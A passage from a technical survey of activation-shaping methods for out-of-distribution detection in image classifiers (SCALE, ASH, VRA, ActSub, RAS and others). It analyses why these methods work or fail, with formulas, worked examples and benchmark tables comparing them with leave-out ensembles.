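Kim and colleagues make the effect on the energy score precise. They prove that, without bias terms, the top logit accounts for a growing share of the energy score as the factor increases. On ResNet-50 the top logit already made up 97.6% of the score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images, and after scaling it made up at least 99.9% for both. SCALE's score is therefore very nearly

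exp(r) × (original top logit)

The rescaled score is the product of two detection signals, the strength of the best class and the spread of the activations. *AdaSCALE* (2025) also describes scaling methods as a fusion of signals, in which either can compensate when the other fails. Suppose an ID image has a top logit of 12 and an OOD image has one of 14, so the original logits put them in the wrong order. Multiplying by the factors from above, 16.9 and 9.6, gives scores of 203 and 134, which corrects the order. *AdaSCALE* criticises using one percentile for all images and makes the percentile depend on the input.

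SCALE also does not change the predicted class if the bias terms are negligible, because it then multiplies all of an image's logits by the same positive factor, exp(r), and the highest stays highest. Larger biases can change the prediction. For example, if two classes have weighted sums of 5.0 and 4.9 and biases of 0 and 0.2, the second class has the higher logit, 5.1 to 5.0. Scaling the activations by 10 multiplies the sums but not the biases, so the first class then has the higher logit, 50 to 49.2. As with ReAct and ASH, taking the prediction from the original logits avoids this problem.

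### Results and a training-time version

SCALE gave ResNet-50 an average FPR95 of 20.1% on the four OOD sets from the original ASH experiments, compared with 22.8% for ASH-S. The table gives results for the same network on the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet-1K.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 75.9% | 89.5% | 76.2% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 75.6% |
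| ASH-S | 79.6% | 96.5% | 75.5% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 76.2% |
| SCALE after 10 more epochs of ordinary training | 82.7% | 96.2% | 76.8% |
| SCALE after 10 epochs of ISH | 84.0% | 96.8% | 76.7% |

Dropping the pruning step gained 1.7 points on the near-OOD sets and almost nothing on the far-OOD sets. Kai Xu and colleagues write that SCALE beats ASH-S on every data set, but in their results ASH-S had the lower FPR95 on Textures, 10.9% against 11.9%. ASH-S also had its biggest advantage over ReAct on Textures, so pruning may help there.

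ISH (intermediate tensor shaping) applies the same factor during training. It trains a finished network for ten more passes through the data (epochs). The network computes its predictions as usual, but when the training software updates the last layer's weights, it multiplies each image's activations by exp(r). Images with spread-out activations therefore have more influence on those weights. This is meant to emphasise the images that look most typical of the known classes. The other layers learn in the ordinary way.

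About half of the near-OOD gain came from training for longer. Ten more epochs of ordinary training raised SCALE's AUROC by 1.3 points, while ISH raised it by 2.7. Kai Xu and colleagues also found that a lower weight decay, a setting that limits the size of the weights, improved detection. They don't make clear whether the ordinary training also used the lower setting, so ISH's reweighting may account for even less of the gain.

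### Shaping as an optimisation problem

A different line of work starts by defining what a good shaping function should achieve and solves for the best one. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, look for a function g that they can apply to each activation h separately. It should widen the gap between the average ID and OOD activations while changing the ID activations as little as possible. They minimise

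E_ID[(g(h) − h)²] − 2λ(E_ID[g(h)] − E_OOD[g(h)])

where E stands for an average and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The best value of g can be found for each h separately, by setting a derivative to zero. The solution is

g*(h) = h + λ(1 − p_OOD(h)/p_ID(h))

where p_ID and p_OOD are the densities of activation values in ID and OOD images. If a value is three times as common in OOD images, g* lowers it by 2λ. If it is half as common, g* raises it by λ/2.

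Using ImageNet and several OOD sets, Xu, Lian and colleagues found that g* lowers the smallest and largest activations and raises those in between. ReAct only caps the largest. Their practical version, VRA, sets activations below one threshold to zero and caps those above another, and VRA+ also adds a constant to the middle range. On ResNet-50 and the four original OOD sets, VRA had an average FPR95 of 25.5% and VRA+ 23.3%, compared with 31.4% for ReAct. They chose the settings using images of Gaussian noise. Detection was nearly perfect when they supplied g* with densities measured on the OOD data itself, but those densities aren't available in practice.

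Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work with the top logit instead of the activations. They divide the range of activation values into 100 intervals and multiply all activations in interval k by a factor θₖ. If interval k originally contributes Iₖ to the top logit, the new top logit is Σₖ θₖIₖ. They choose the factors that maximise the average difference in this new logit between ID and OOD images. They fix the length of the vector θ because scaling it up would otherwise increase the difference without limit. The best θₖ is proportional to interval k's average contribution for ID images minus its average contribution for OOD images.

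With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the resulting function closely resembled ReAct and VRA, but it reversed the sign of low activations, which VRA sets to zero. Zhao and colleagues then dropped the OOD term. This works because the average contributions for ID and OOD images usually have nearly the same pattern, but the OOD ones are smaller. Subtracting a smaller copy of a vector from it leaves its direction unchanged. On iNaturalist, the AUROC was 96.6% without OOD data and 96.5% with it. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, where dropping the OOD term lowered the AUROC from 70.2% to 59.3%. The OOD contributions there were 91% as large as the ID ones, so the difference between them was small and pointed in quite a different direction from the ID contributions.

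In both this work and the SCALE analysis, very large activations are a sign of unfamiliar images and should count for less. The two differ on small activations, which both optimal functions suppress or reverse but SCALE enlarges along with the rest. The gains from ASH-P favour the optimisation account of small activations.

However, the function is "optimal" only among those that treat each activation separately. Both example vectors contain the value 3, which SCALE turns into 9.1 in the peaked vector and 18.5 in the flat one. A function of the single activation must return the same output for both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent ASH for this reason. On ResNet-50, averaged over eight OOD sets, their function had an AUROC of 88.6%, the same as VRA and below the 90.3% of ASH-S. So a whole-vector statistic such as r evidently adds information that adjusting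 each value separately can't capture.

All of these solutions depend on what the OOD inputs are like. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective that rewards features for separating ID from OOD distributions and penalises them for retaining unnecessary information. Different assumptions about the OOD distribution then reproduce the properties of different existing shaping functions.

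### Activations that don't affect the prediction

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a weakness in how SCALE measures spread. Inputs with different activations can have the same logits but different values of r.

Suppose a logit is the sum of two activations, and s₂ counts only the larger one. The vectors (5, 5) and (9, 1) both give a logit of 10. But r is 2 for (5, 5) and 1.11 for (9, 1), so SCALE turns the logits into 73.9 and 30.4. The scores differ because r depends on how the total is split between the two activations, which has no effect on the original logit.

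Zöngür and colleagues remove this effect with a singular value decomposition of the last layer's weights, which sorts the directions in activation space by how strongly they affect the logits. They split each activation vector into a "decisive" part along the strongest directions and an "insignificant" part along the rest. They place the boundary so that the two parts have about the same average length. In the example, the decisive part of both vectors is (5, 5).

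The ActSub method applies SCALE to the decisive part and computes the energy score. For the insignificant part, it computes the average cosine similarity to the most similar images in a random 10% of the training data. It then multiplies the two scores, with an exponent chosen on validation data to balance them. The table gives the AUROC of ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
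|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| Cosine similarity on the insignificant part | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| Both parts combined (ActSub) | 84.2% | 97.0% |

Removing the insignificant part improved near-OOD detection by 3.5 points, which supports the idea that this part interferes with shaping. But far-OOD detection got worse by 2.9 points, and on Textures the AUROC fell from 97.4% to 89.1%. Some of SCALE's ability to reject very different images must therefore come from directions that hardly affect the prediction, and the cosine score recovers that ability.

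On the four original OOD sets, ActSub raised AUROC from SCALE's 95.71% to 96.74% and lowered FPR95 from 20.05% to 15.14%. Adding a distance score does not by itself explain the gain. When Zöngür and colleagues combined SCALE with an existing cosine-similarity method that uses the whole activation vector, the result was slightly worse than SCALE alone, with an FPR95 of 20.6%. However, ActSub needs training images, which SCALE does not.

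### When a change in scores improves the ranking

The SCALE proposition and both optimisation problems concern averages, but the AUROC counts pairs. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show what this difference means for any method that alters features. Leaving ties aside, the change in AUROC is exactly

(share of ID–OOD pairs corrected) − (share of pairs spoiled)

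The rise from 84% to 90% that Guglielmo and Masana measured for SCALE on ImageNet could come from correcting the order of 9 in every 100 pairs and reversing 3 that were already correct. Under the approximate score above, SCALE corrects a pair when the ID image's r exceeds the OOD image's r by more than the logarithm of the ratio of the OOD image's top logit to the ID image's. If the top logits are 12 for the ID image and 14 for the OOD image, r must differ by more than about 0.15. If the OOD image's top logit is twice as high, the difference must exceed about 0.69. SCALE can therefore help even where the average γ differs between ID and OOD images in the wrong direction, as long as r is higher for the ID image in enough of the pairs with similar top logits.

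Wang and Xiao prove that, for small changes, only pairs with almost equal starting scores matter. They also prove that no fixed change can help against every kind of OOD input. If a method reverses the order of even one pair of inputs, AUROC would be lower on a test containing only that pair.

In their experiments, they moved feature vectors towards the regions where the training features of known classes lie, a change designed so that it could only raise an image's score. A rule chosen on ImageNet raised the AUROC on held-out images from 71.8% to 72.9%, but lowered it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by about half a point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, because the scores of OOD images rose too much. Wang and Xiao did not count corrected and spoiled pairs for SCALE, so we still don't know which pairs it corrects.

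### Random values as a test

Several of these explanations don't easily fit the ASH variant that assigns random values to the surviving activations. At p = 65, Djurisic and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.8% for this variant, compared with 86.2% for the plain energy score. The SCALE analysis can't account for the gain, because random values erase the difference between peaked and flat activations and leave no quantity like r.

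A method that Guglielmo and Masana call RAS provides similar evidence without the randomness. It replaces an image's largest activation with the average largest activation of the training images, its second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values and therefore the same r. On ImageNet, RAS still improved the energy score's AUROC from 84.0% to 86.6%, so the spread of activations isn't the only source of information. SCALE reached 90.4%, so the spread does matter.

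The optimisation account explains the random variant's results better. A random value between 0 and 10 averages 5 whatever the original activation was, so the variant removes low activations and reduces the highest relative to the middle range, roughly as VRA does. The account also suggests why the benefit shrinks at p = 90, where the variant removes many of the middle activations that g* would raise. Wang and Xiao's formula is compatible with any outcome, since it only counts the pairs afterwards.

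Kim and colleagues measured how much of each image's evidence for its predicted class comes from activations that lower that class's logit. This share tended to be smaller for ID images than for OOD images on every network they examined, which suggests that the surviving units in an ID image more consistently support the same class. If three surviving units have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for the predicted class, replacing their activations with random values that average 5 gives an expected logit of 4.5. If the second weight is −0.3 instead, the expected logit is only 1.5. An ID image whose most active units support the same class can thus keep a high score even after its activation values are replaced.

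## When does activation shaping fail?

Published results for ASH on CIFAR-10 differ widely. Djurisic and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.6% for ASH-S on a DenseNet-101, averaged over six OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues tested ASH on a ResNet-18 in OpenOOD v1.5 and report 75.3% on the near-OOD sets and 78.5% on the far-OOD sets. Plain MSP did much better on the same ResNet-18, scoring 88.0% and 90.7%.

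### The conflict on CIFAR-10

The two experiments differ in the network, its training, the OOD sets, the percentage p of activations removed and probably the ASH variant. Guglielmo and Masana ran all three variants on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks. Their ASH-B results average 75.4% on the near sets and 78.6% on the far sets, almost the same as OpenOOD's figures, so OpenOOD's "ASH" is probably ASH-B. ASH-S did better, averaging 80.3% and 84.2%, but was still worse than the MSP.

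The table compares average AUROCs from the two experiments, using Guglielmo and Masana's results for ResNet-18.

| Method | DenseNet-101, six OOD sets | ResNet-18, OpenOOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 94.6% | 90.0% |
| ReAct | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| DICE | 95.2% | 82.3% |
| ASH-P | 95.2% | 89.5% |
| ASH-B | 96.0% | 77.5% |
| ASH-S | 96.6% | 82.9% |

The OOD sets explain only part of the difference. Djurisic and colleagues tested on house numbers, Textures, Places365, cropped LSUN, resized LSUN and iSUN. OpenOOD keeps the first three, excludes resized LSUN because of its artefacts, and adds MNIST and two near-OOD sets. ASH-S averaged 96.6% over the original six sets, so it must have averaged at least 93.2% on the three shared ones, even if it scored 100% on the others. On ResNet-18, it averaged 82.6% on those three, compared with 90.2% for the energy score.

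The choice of p doesn't explain the rest. On the DenseNet, Djurisic and colleagues used p = 95, which keeps about 17 of 342 activations. For a ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues used OpenOOD's validation outliers to choose among seven values from 65 to 95. They ended up with 65, the lowest, and ASH-S still had an AUROC of 85.2%, against 89.6% for the energy score. A lower p might have helped, but mostly by bringing ASH-S closer to the plain energy score. At p = 0, ASH-S multiplies every image's activations by the same constant, e, which hardly changes how the images rank.

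The remaining possible causes are the network and its training, which both differed between the two experiments. DICE also helped on the DenseNet and did serious harm on the ResNet-18, so the cause isn't specific to ASH. Chance differences between training runs are too small to explain the failure, since ASH's standard deviation across OpenOOD's three runs was at most 2.6 points. The ResNet-18 architecture alone isn't enough to cause it, because ASH-S raised a ResNet-18's AUROC from 80.2% to 81.5% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and from 87.5% to 90.5% with ImageNet-200.

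One partial explanation is the shape of the activations. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks, OOD images have flatter activations than ID images, with weaker top activations and stronger low ones. ASH-S scales flatter activations by a larger factor, which helps when they come from ID images, but here they tend to come from OOD images. ASH-P has no scaling factor and lost only half a point on ResNet-18, which fits this account. However, Guglielmo and Masana found the same average pattern on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where ASH-S helped, so the average shape alone isn't enough to predict whether ASH will fail.

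### Networks with negative activations

The ResNets in these tests apply a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, before the last layer, but many newer networks don't. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet networks from a public leaderboard, and eight of them can have negative penultimate activations. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, typically apply layer normalisation near the end, which centres each image's activations around zero.

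ASH-S and SCALE both multiply activations by exp(r), where r = s₁/s₂, s₁ is the sum of all the activations, and s₂ is the sum of the top ones. The table shows how r changes when only the signs of four activations change, with the top two values counted in s₂.

| Activations | s₁ | s₂ | r | Factor exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 7 | 1.43 | 4.17 |
| 4, 3, −2, −1 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.77 |
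| 4, −3, −2, 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| −4, 3, −2, 1 | −2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| −4, −3, −2, 1 | −8 | −1 | 8 | 2,981 |

When no values are negative, r is at least 1 and measures how widely the activation is spread, but when the signs are mixed, it mostly measures how far positive and negative values cancel. In the last row, both sums are negative and the factor becomes very large. This should be rare in a network whose activations are centred on zero, because the top values normally have a clearly positive sum. The usual problem is that s₁ is close to zero and carries little information.

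The next table gives Guglielmo and Masana's AUROCs for networks trained on ImageNet, averaged over five OOD sets. Each method with an adjustable setting used its best value. Of the five networks, only ResNet-50 has no negative activations. RAS is a repair described below.

| Network | Energy score | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 88.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
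| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 84.3% | 63.2% | 47.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.4% | 77.9% | 31.7% | 31.0% | 32.6% | 60.1% | 83.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.4% | 80.9% | 16.9% | 65.3% | 26.9% | 65.2% | 84.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 79.1% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 22.7% | 68.6% | 81.5% |

Only ViT-B/16 is a transformer. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, like ResNet, so the failure isn't limited to transformers.

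An AUROC of 22.7% is much worse than guessing, since a random OOD image outscores a random ID image about 77% of the time. Kim and colleagues found nearly the same result for ASH-S on ViT-B/16 (22.9%), and between 20% and 24% on three other transformers. Yang, Kim and Bahk report a milder failure, describing ASH as near chance on a vision transformer. They may have used a different variant or percentage, since ASH-B is also near chance in the table.

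Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute the failure to an assumption that activations are sparse, which holds for ReLU networks but not for transformers. Guglielmo and Masana, like Kim and colleagues, put more weight on the ratio r. But ASH-P never computes r, and it did as badly as ASH-S on ViT-B/16. SCALE uses the same ratio and removes nothing, and its AUROC was only about four points below the energy score's. So removing activations seems to do most of the damage there. (Guglielmo and Masana list ASH-P as applicable to transformers, which their own measurements contradict.)

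This probably happens because ASH removes the lowest values, which are no longer the weakest signals when activations can be negative. An activation of −3 with a weight of −0.5 adds 1.5 to a class's logit, but ASH sets it to zero before it removes an activation of 0.1. Only large positive values remain. Kim and colleagues found that OOD images have more extreme activations than ID images on both sides of zero in several of these networks. The remaining values may therefore be larger for OOD images, which would explain why the ranking reverses. ReAct avoids the problem because it only caps high values, and it improved on the energy score in all four networks with negative activations.

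### Replacing the values with a fixed profile

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), published in 2026, keeps the order of an image's activations but replaces their values with a reference profile, the average sorted activations of ID images. Suppose the reference values are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and a test image has activations (−6, 2, 7, 0). The third unit is the most active, followed by the second, the fourth and the first, so RAS replaces the vector with (−3, 1, 3, −1). RAS can handle negative values because it doesn't use a ratio or remove any units.

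RAS has no percentage to tune. It needs ID images for the reference profile, but a small unlabelled sample is enough, and the images needn't come from the training set. In a timing test on ResNet-18, it added 6% to the running time. On ResNet-50, it lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.17% to 76.04%.

On ViT-B/16, RAS raised the energy score's AUROC by about nine points. On CIFAR-10 it scored 90.2%, against 90.0% for the energy score, so it avoided the harm ASH did there but added almost nothing. It improved results on Textures and Places365 but worsened them on handwritten digits and house numbers. Guglielmo and Masana's claim that RAS beats every compared method in all but one of eight settings holds for FPR95 but not for AUROC, by which it was best in only five. On ResNet-50 it was almost four points behind SCALE.

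A separate comparison included AdaSCALE, which adjusts SCALE's percentage for each image. One of its two versions had a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight settings, usually by about a point or two. But AdaSCALE needs tuning, plus a gradient calculation for every image, and both versions did worse than RAS on CIFAR-10.

Lowering and raising activations both contribute to RAS's improvement. On ImageNet, a partial version that only lowers activations above the reference, as ReAct does with a single cap, improved the AUROC by 2.0 points. A version that only raises activations below the reference improved it by 2.2 points, and the full method by 2.9. The gap between the average energy scores of ID and OOD images shrank from 4.85 to 4.39, but detection still improved because the scores within each group varied less. The standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for ID images and from about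 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images.

### Repairing the scaling factor

Another approach is to keep SCALE and correct its ratio. A 2025 method called LTS, from two of ASH's inventors and a colleague, replaces negative activations with zero before computing r. This keeps r at 1 or above, but r then ignores all the negative activations. Kim and colleagues use absolute values instead:

r_abs = (sum of all |hᵢ|) / (sum of the largest |hᵢ|)

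All five vectors in the sign-flipping table then have r_abs = 10/7 = 1.43. For networks without negative activations, r_abs equals the original r.

Their full method also penalises contradictory evidence. Each activation, multiplied by its weight, either raises or lowers the predicted class's logit. With C₊ for the total of the contributions that raise it and C₋ for the size of those that lower it, the "anti-coherence" of an image is

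A = C₋ / (C₊ + C₋)

and the scaling factor becomes exp(r_abs − λA), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the activations are (4, −3, −2, 1) and the predicted class's weights are (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2). The contributions are 2.0, 1.2, −0.6 and 0.2, so C₊ is 3.4, C₋ is 0.6 and A is 0.15. With λ = 12, the value used for ViT-B/16, the penalty multiplies the scaling factor by exp(−1.8) = 0.17. For an image with A = 0.25, it would multiply the factor by 0.05. The first image therefore keeps 3.3 times as much of its scaling factor as the second, which helps because OOD images tend to have a higher A.

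The table gives AUROCs averaged over the same five OOD sets for ImageNet. The last column is for the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance to the average features of each class.

| Network | Energy score | ASH-S | SCALE | SCALE with absolute values | With anti-coherence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.7% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 66.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.6% | 47.9% | 50.8% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
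| ConvNeXt-B | 57.6% | 26.6% | 64.3% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 22.9% | 68.3% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 86.8% |
| Swin-B | 64.2% | 23.6% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 77.7% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| BEiTv2-B | 78.7% | 20.1% | 66.8% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 88.7% |

Taking absolute values provided most of the improvement over SCALE on EfficientNet-B1, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16. It did not change the AUROC of DeiT3-B, a transformer on which the original SCALE already worked. LTS's simpler correction, applied to SCALE, reached 78.7% on ViT-B/16 but only 75.4% on BEiTv2-B, which is lower than the energy score's result.

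The repaired method beat the Mahalanobis score by 24 points on ResNet-50, but it still did worse on every network in the table that has negative activations. An engineer with a transformer and access to its training features therefore has little reason to choose activation shaping. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall, and the case for their method is strongest when training data is unavailable.

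The method needs no training data, but it does need validation outliers to choose p and λ from 80 combinations. ASH-S and SCALE had only seven options each, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.6%, compared with 89.6% for the energy score, but the search picked the lowest available p and the highest λ. Most of that gain therefore probably came from the penalty, with little from the ratio. On CIFAR-100 the method scored 79.4%, no better than the energy score's 79.5%.

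The AUROCs of the two 2026 repairs can be roughly compared, because both papers report nearly the same AUROCs for the energy score on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, anti-coherence scaling reached 82.9% with tuning and RAS reached 81.5% without it. The FPR95 values cannot be compared, probably because the papers define the metric differently. For the energy score on ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report an FPR95 of 50.5%, while Kim and colleagues report 64.9%.

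### Using the activations before pooling

*Catalyst* (2026) uses information unavailable to the methods above. A convolutional network usually ends with a small grid of values for each feature, showing how strongly the feature appears in each part of the image. Global average pooling reduces each grid to its mean, which becomes one penultimate activation.

Suppose one feature is 1 in every cell of a 7 × 7 grid, and another is 49 in one cell and 0 in the other 48. Both have a mean of 1, but their maximums are 1 and 49 and their standard deviations are 0 and 6.9. Kim and colleagues describe *Catalyst* as using such statistics to compute a scaling factor.

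*Catalyst* doesn't fix the failure on ViT-B/16, which has no step that pools a grid of features. Kim and colleagues left the method out of their comparison for that reason. They note that DAVIS, a related method, also works on Swin and ConvNeXt, which do have this step.

### Choosing settings without outliers

Engineers usually choose p for ASH and SCALE using validation outliers. Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD and found that the choice of set could change the detectors' ranking. A published ranking may therefore depend partly on which outliers the researchers used for tuning.

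Their alternative, described earlier, does hold out training classes, but only to choose the settings. It trains N extra networks, each without M randomly chosen classes, and draws S samples per network that mix images of known and left-out classes. It then searches for the detector settings φ with the lowest average loss:

ℓ(φ | M) = (1/(N·S)) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(φ; network i, sample j)

where L can be the FPR95 or the negative of the AUROC. For ASH, φ is just p. (The paper's algorithms print "arg max" where the text calls for minimising the loss, which appears to be a slip.)

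Mondal and colleagues reason that left-out images lie close to the known classes, so settings that reject them should also reject more distant images. They also want M, the number of left-out classes, to be small, because a network that has lost many classes differs too much from the original. To choose M, they test the best settings for each value on fresh samples and keep the settings with the lowest loss. But this rule compares losses from different tasks, so it can favour a value of M whose left-out classes happen to be easy to detect, rather than one whose settings transfer well.

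The procedure also takes a lot of compute for a method whose main attraction is that it needs no retraining. An engineer would have to train 15 extra networks, five for each of three values of M. Those networks can be reused to tune many detectors, but only for the same architecture and training data.

Activation shaping can also be tuned on substitutes that are easier to obtain than real outliers. ReAct and VRA were tuned on images of Gaussian noise, and Mondal and colleagues also tried training images with small adversarial changes. Both substitutes require choosing a setting, either the noise level or the size of the change, and the results varied considerably with the noise level. An adversarially altered image of a dog still shows a dog, so it isn't OOD by the label-based definition. Neither substitute was consistently best across data sets and networks.

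Tuning p does not always fix ASH. On CIFAR-10, ASH-S was still about four points below the energy score at the best p that Kim and colleagues found. On ViT-B/16, ASH-S did far worse than the energy score even at its best setting. The unshaped energy score is therefore worth including among the candidates when tuning, since this would probably have exposed both failures before deployment.

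## Which approach does better on the same benchmark shifts?

No published study appears to have directly compared leave-out ensembles with activation shaping. OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, covers about 40 methods, including ReAct, DICE and ASH, but reports no results for a leave-out ensemble. The broad comparisons of 2025 and 2026 also omit leave-out ensembles. Any comparison therefore has to combine results from separate papers.

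### DenseNets trained on CIFAR

Vyas and colleagues tested DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with cropped and resized LSUN scenes as OOD images, as did Djurisic and colleagues. The networks probably have the same design. The DenseNet in the leave-out experiments has a depth of 100 and adds 12 features at each step, which gives it 342 penultimate activations, the same number as the network that Djurisic and colleagues call DenseNet-101.

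The table compares leave-out with ASH-S, the best ASH variant in these tests. The leave-out figures for house numbers (SVHN) come from the 2019 rerun by Techapanurak and colleagues. Both original papers count ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 values are comparable.

| Known classes | OOD images | Measure | Leave-out | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | FPR95 (lower is better) | 4.5% | 0.9% |
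| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | AUROC | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | AUROC | 94.4% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | FPR95 (lower is better) | 17.0% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | FPR95 (lower is better) | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | AUROC | 75.8% | at least 94.7% |

The leave-out FPR95 values are averages over five random splits of the classes. The last ASH-S figure is a lower bound, calculated from its 90.0% average over six OOD sets and its results on four of them. To reach that average, ASH-S must have scored at least 94.7% on house numbers, even if it was perfect on cropped LSUN.

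ASH-S does better in four of the six rows, and leave-out does better on resized LSUN with both sets of known classes. The rows are not equally strong evidence, though, because the two papers started from different networks and may have used different versions of the images.

The house-number images give the cleanest comparison because they have neither the black frame nor the resizing artefacts, and the CIFAR-100 networks had similar baselines. Plain MSP had an AUROC of 75.4% in the ASH experiments and 77.4% in the leave-out rerun. ASH-S improved on its baseline by at least 19 points, while leave-out scored slightly below its own.

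On resized LSUN, the MSP baseline scored 69.2% in the ASH experiments and 78.4% in the rerun, so part of the gap between ASH-S and leave-out existed before either method was applied. Both original papers report ODIN, so comparing each method with ODIN gives a rough correction. With CIFAR-100, leave-out cut ODIN's FPR95 on resized LSUN from 44.0% to 20.2%, and ASH-S cut it from 65.2% to 51.3%. On cropped LSUN, leave-out barely changed it (17.6% to 17.0%), while ASH-S nearly halved it (10.5% to 5.5%). The ranking in the table therefore stays the same after the correction. The two ODIN baselines aren't quite equivalent, however, because the leave-out comparison used ODIN results tuned on each test set.

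Leave-out's advantage on resized LSUN is still suspect, because those images contain artefacts and Vyas and colleagues tuned their method on iSUN, which may share them. In the leave-out tests, the cropped images have a black frame, and removing it lowered leave-out's AUROC by about six points on CIFAR-100. The ASH tests probably included the frame too, because the MSP scored 85.6% on their cropped images, closer to the rerun's 82.9% with the frame than to its 78.5% without. If they didn't, ASH-S's lead on those images is more impressive than it looks.

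Leave-out also had the advantage of using five networks, while ASH-S used one. The choice of settings favoured ASH-S. Djurisic and colleagues describe their values of p as the best-performing ones and mention no separate validation outliers for choosing them, while leave-out had to use one setting, chosen on iSUN, for every test set. Leave-out also nudges the input and ASH-S doesn't, but adding a nudge to ASH would probably make little difference. When Djurisic and colleagues combined ASH with ODIN's nudge and temperature, the average FPR95 over six sets fell from 41.4% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 and rose from 15.1% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10.

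None of the six OOD sets in the ASH experiments consists mainly of objects, which are what leave-out detects best. For objects, the nearest evidence comes from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and it favors leave-out. ASH scored only 75.3% on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, which show objects, because flat activations there tend to belong to OOD images. Split-Ensemble, the later leave-out method from Chen and colleagues, reached 89.6% on one of those two sets, CIFAR-100. A plain network scored about the same in both experiments (88.0% on the two near-OOD sets and 87.4% on CIFAR-100), so different baselines are unlikely to explain the gap. ASH probably does better on house numbers with a DenseNet, and leave-out on new objects with a ResNet-18.

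### The families in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 tests many kinds of method under the same rules. Its results date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a baseline for later methods. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods it tested, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

| Family | Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
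| Classifier output | MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Classifier output | Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Classifier output | ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Activation shaping | ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| Activation shaping | ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Distance | Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distance | Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
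| Distance and output | ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Changed training | LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 91.5% |
| Real outliers | Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | – | – |

ASH had the best results in the main comparison on both the near-OOD and far-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, but it did worse than almost every other method on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score, by contrast, was the best post-hoc method on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 but came five points below the MSP on those for ImageNet-1K.

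The original case for the leave-out ensemble was that it beat ODIN. On CIFAR-10, however, ODIN did worse than the MSP, the simplest baseline, trailing it by five points on the near-OOD sets. With this network, a method could beat ODIN comfortably and still be no better than the MSP.

Progress has also been uneven. On ImageNet-1K, ASH scores 10.5 points higher than the MSP on the far sets but only 2.2 points higher on the near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

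No method wins everywhere. Zhang and colleagues partly blame inconsistent testing, since authors who each picked their own test sets could each report a winner. The benchmark's own set-up may also explain some of the pattern. Methods that change the training did well on CIFAR, where the networks were trained from scratch for 100 epochs. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues used the original authors' networks where they could, and otherwise fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 30 epochs at a low learning rate. That may be too little training for a new loss to reshape the features. Post-hoc methods need no retraining, which gives them an advantage at that scale.

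### What data augmentation adds

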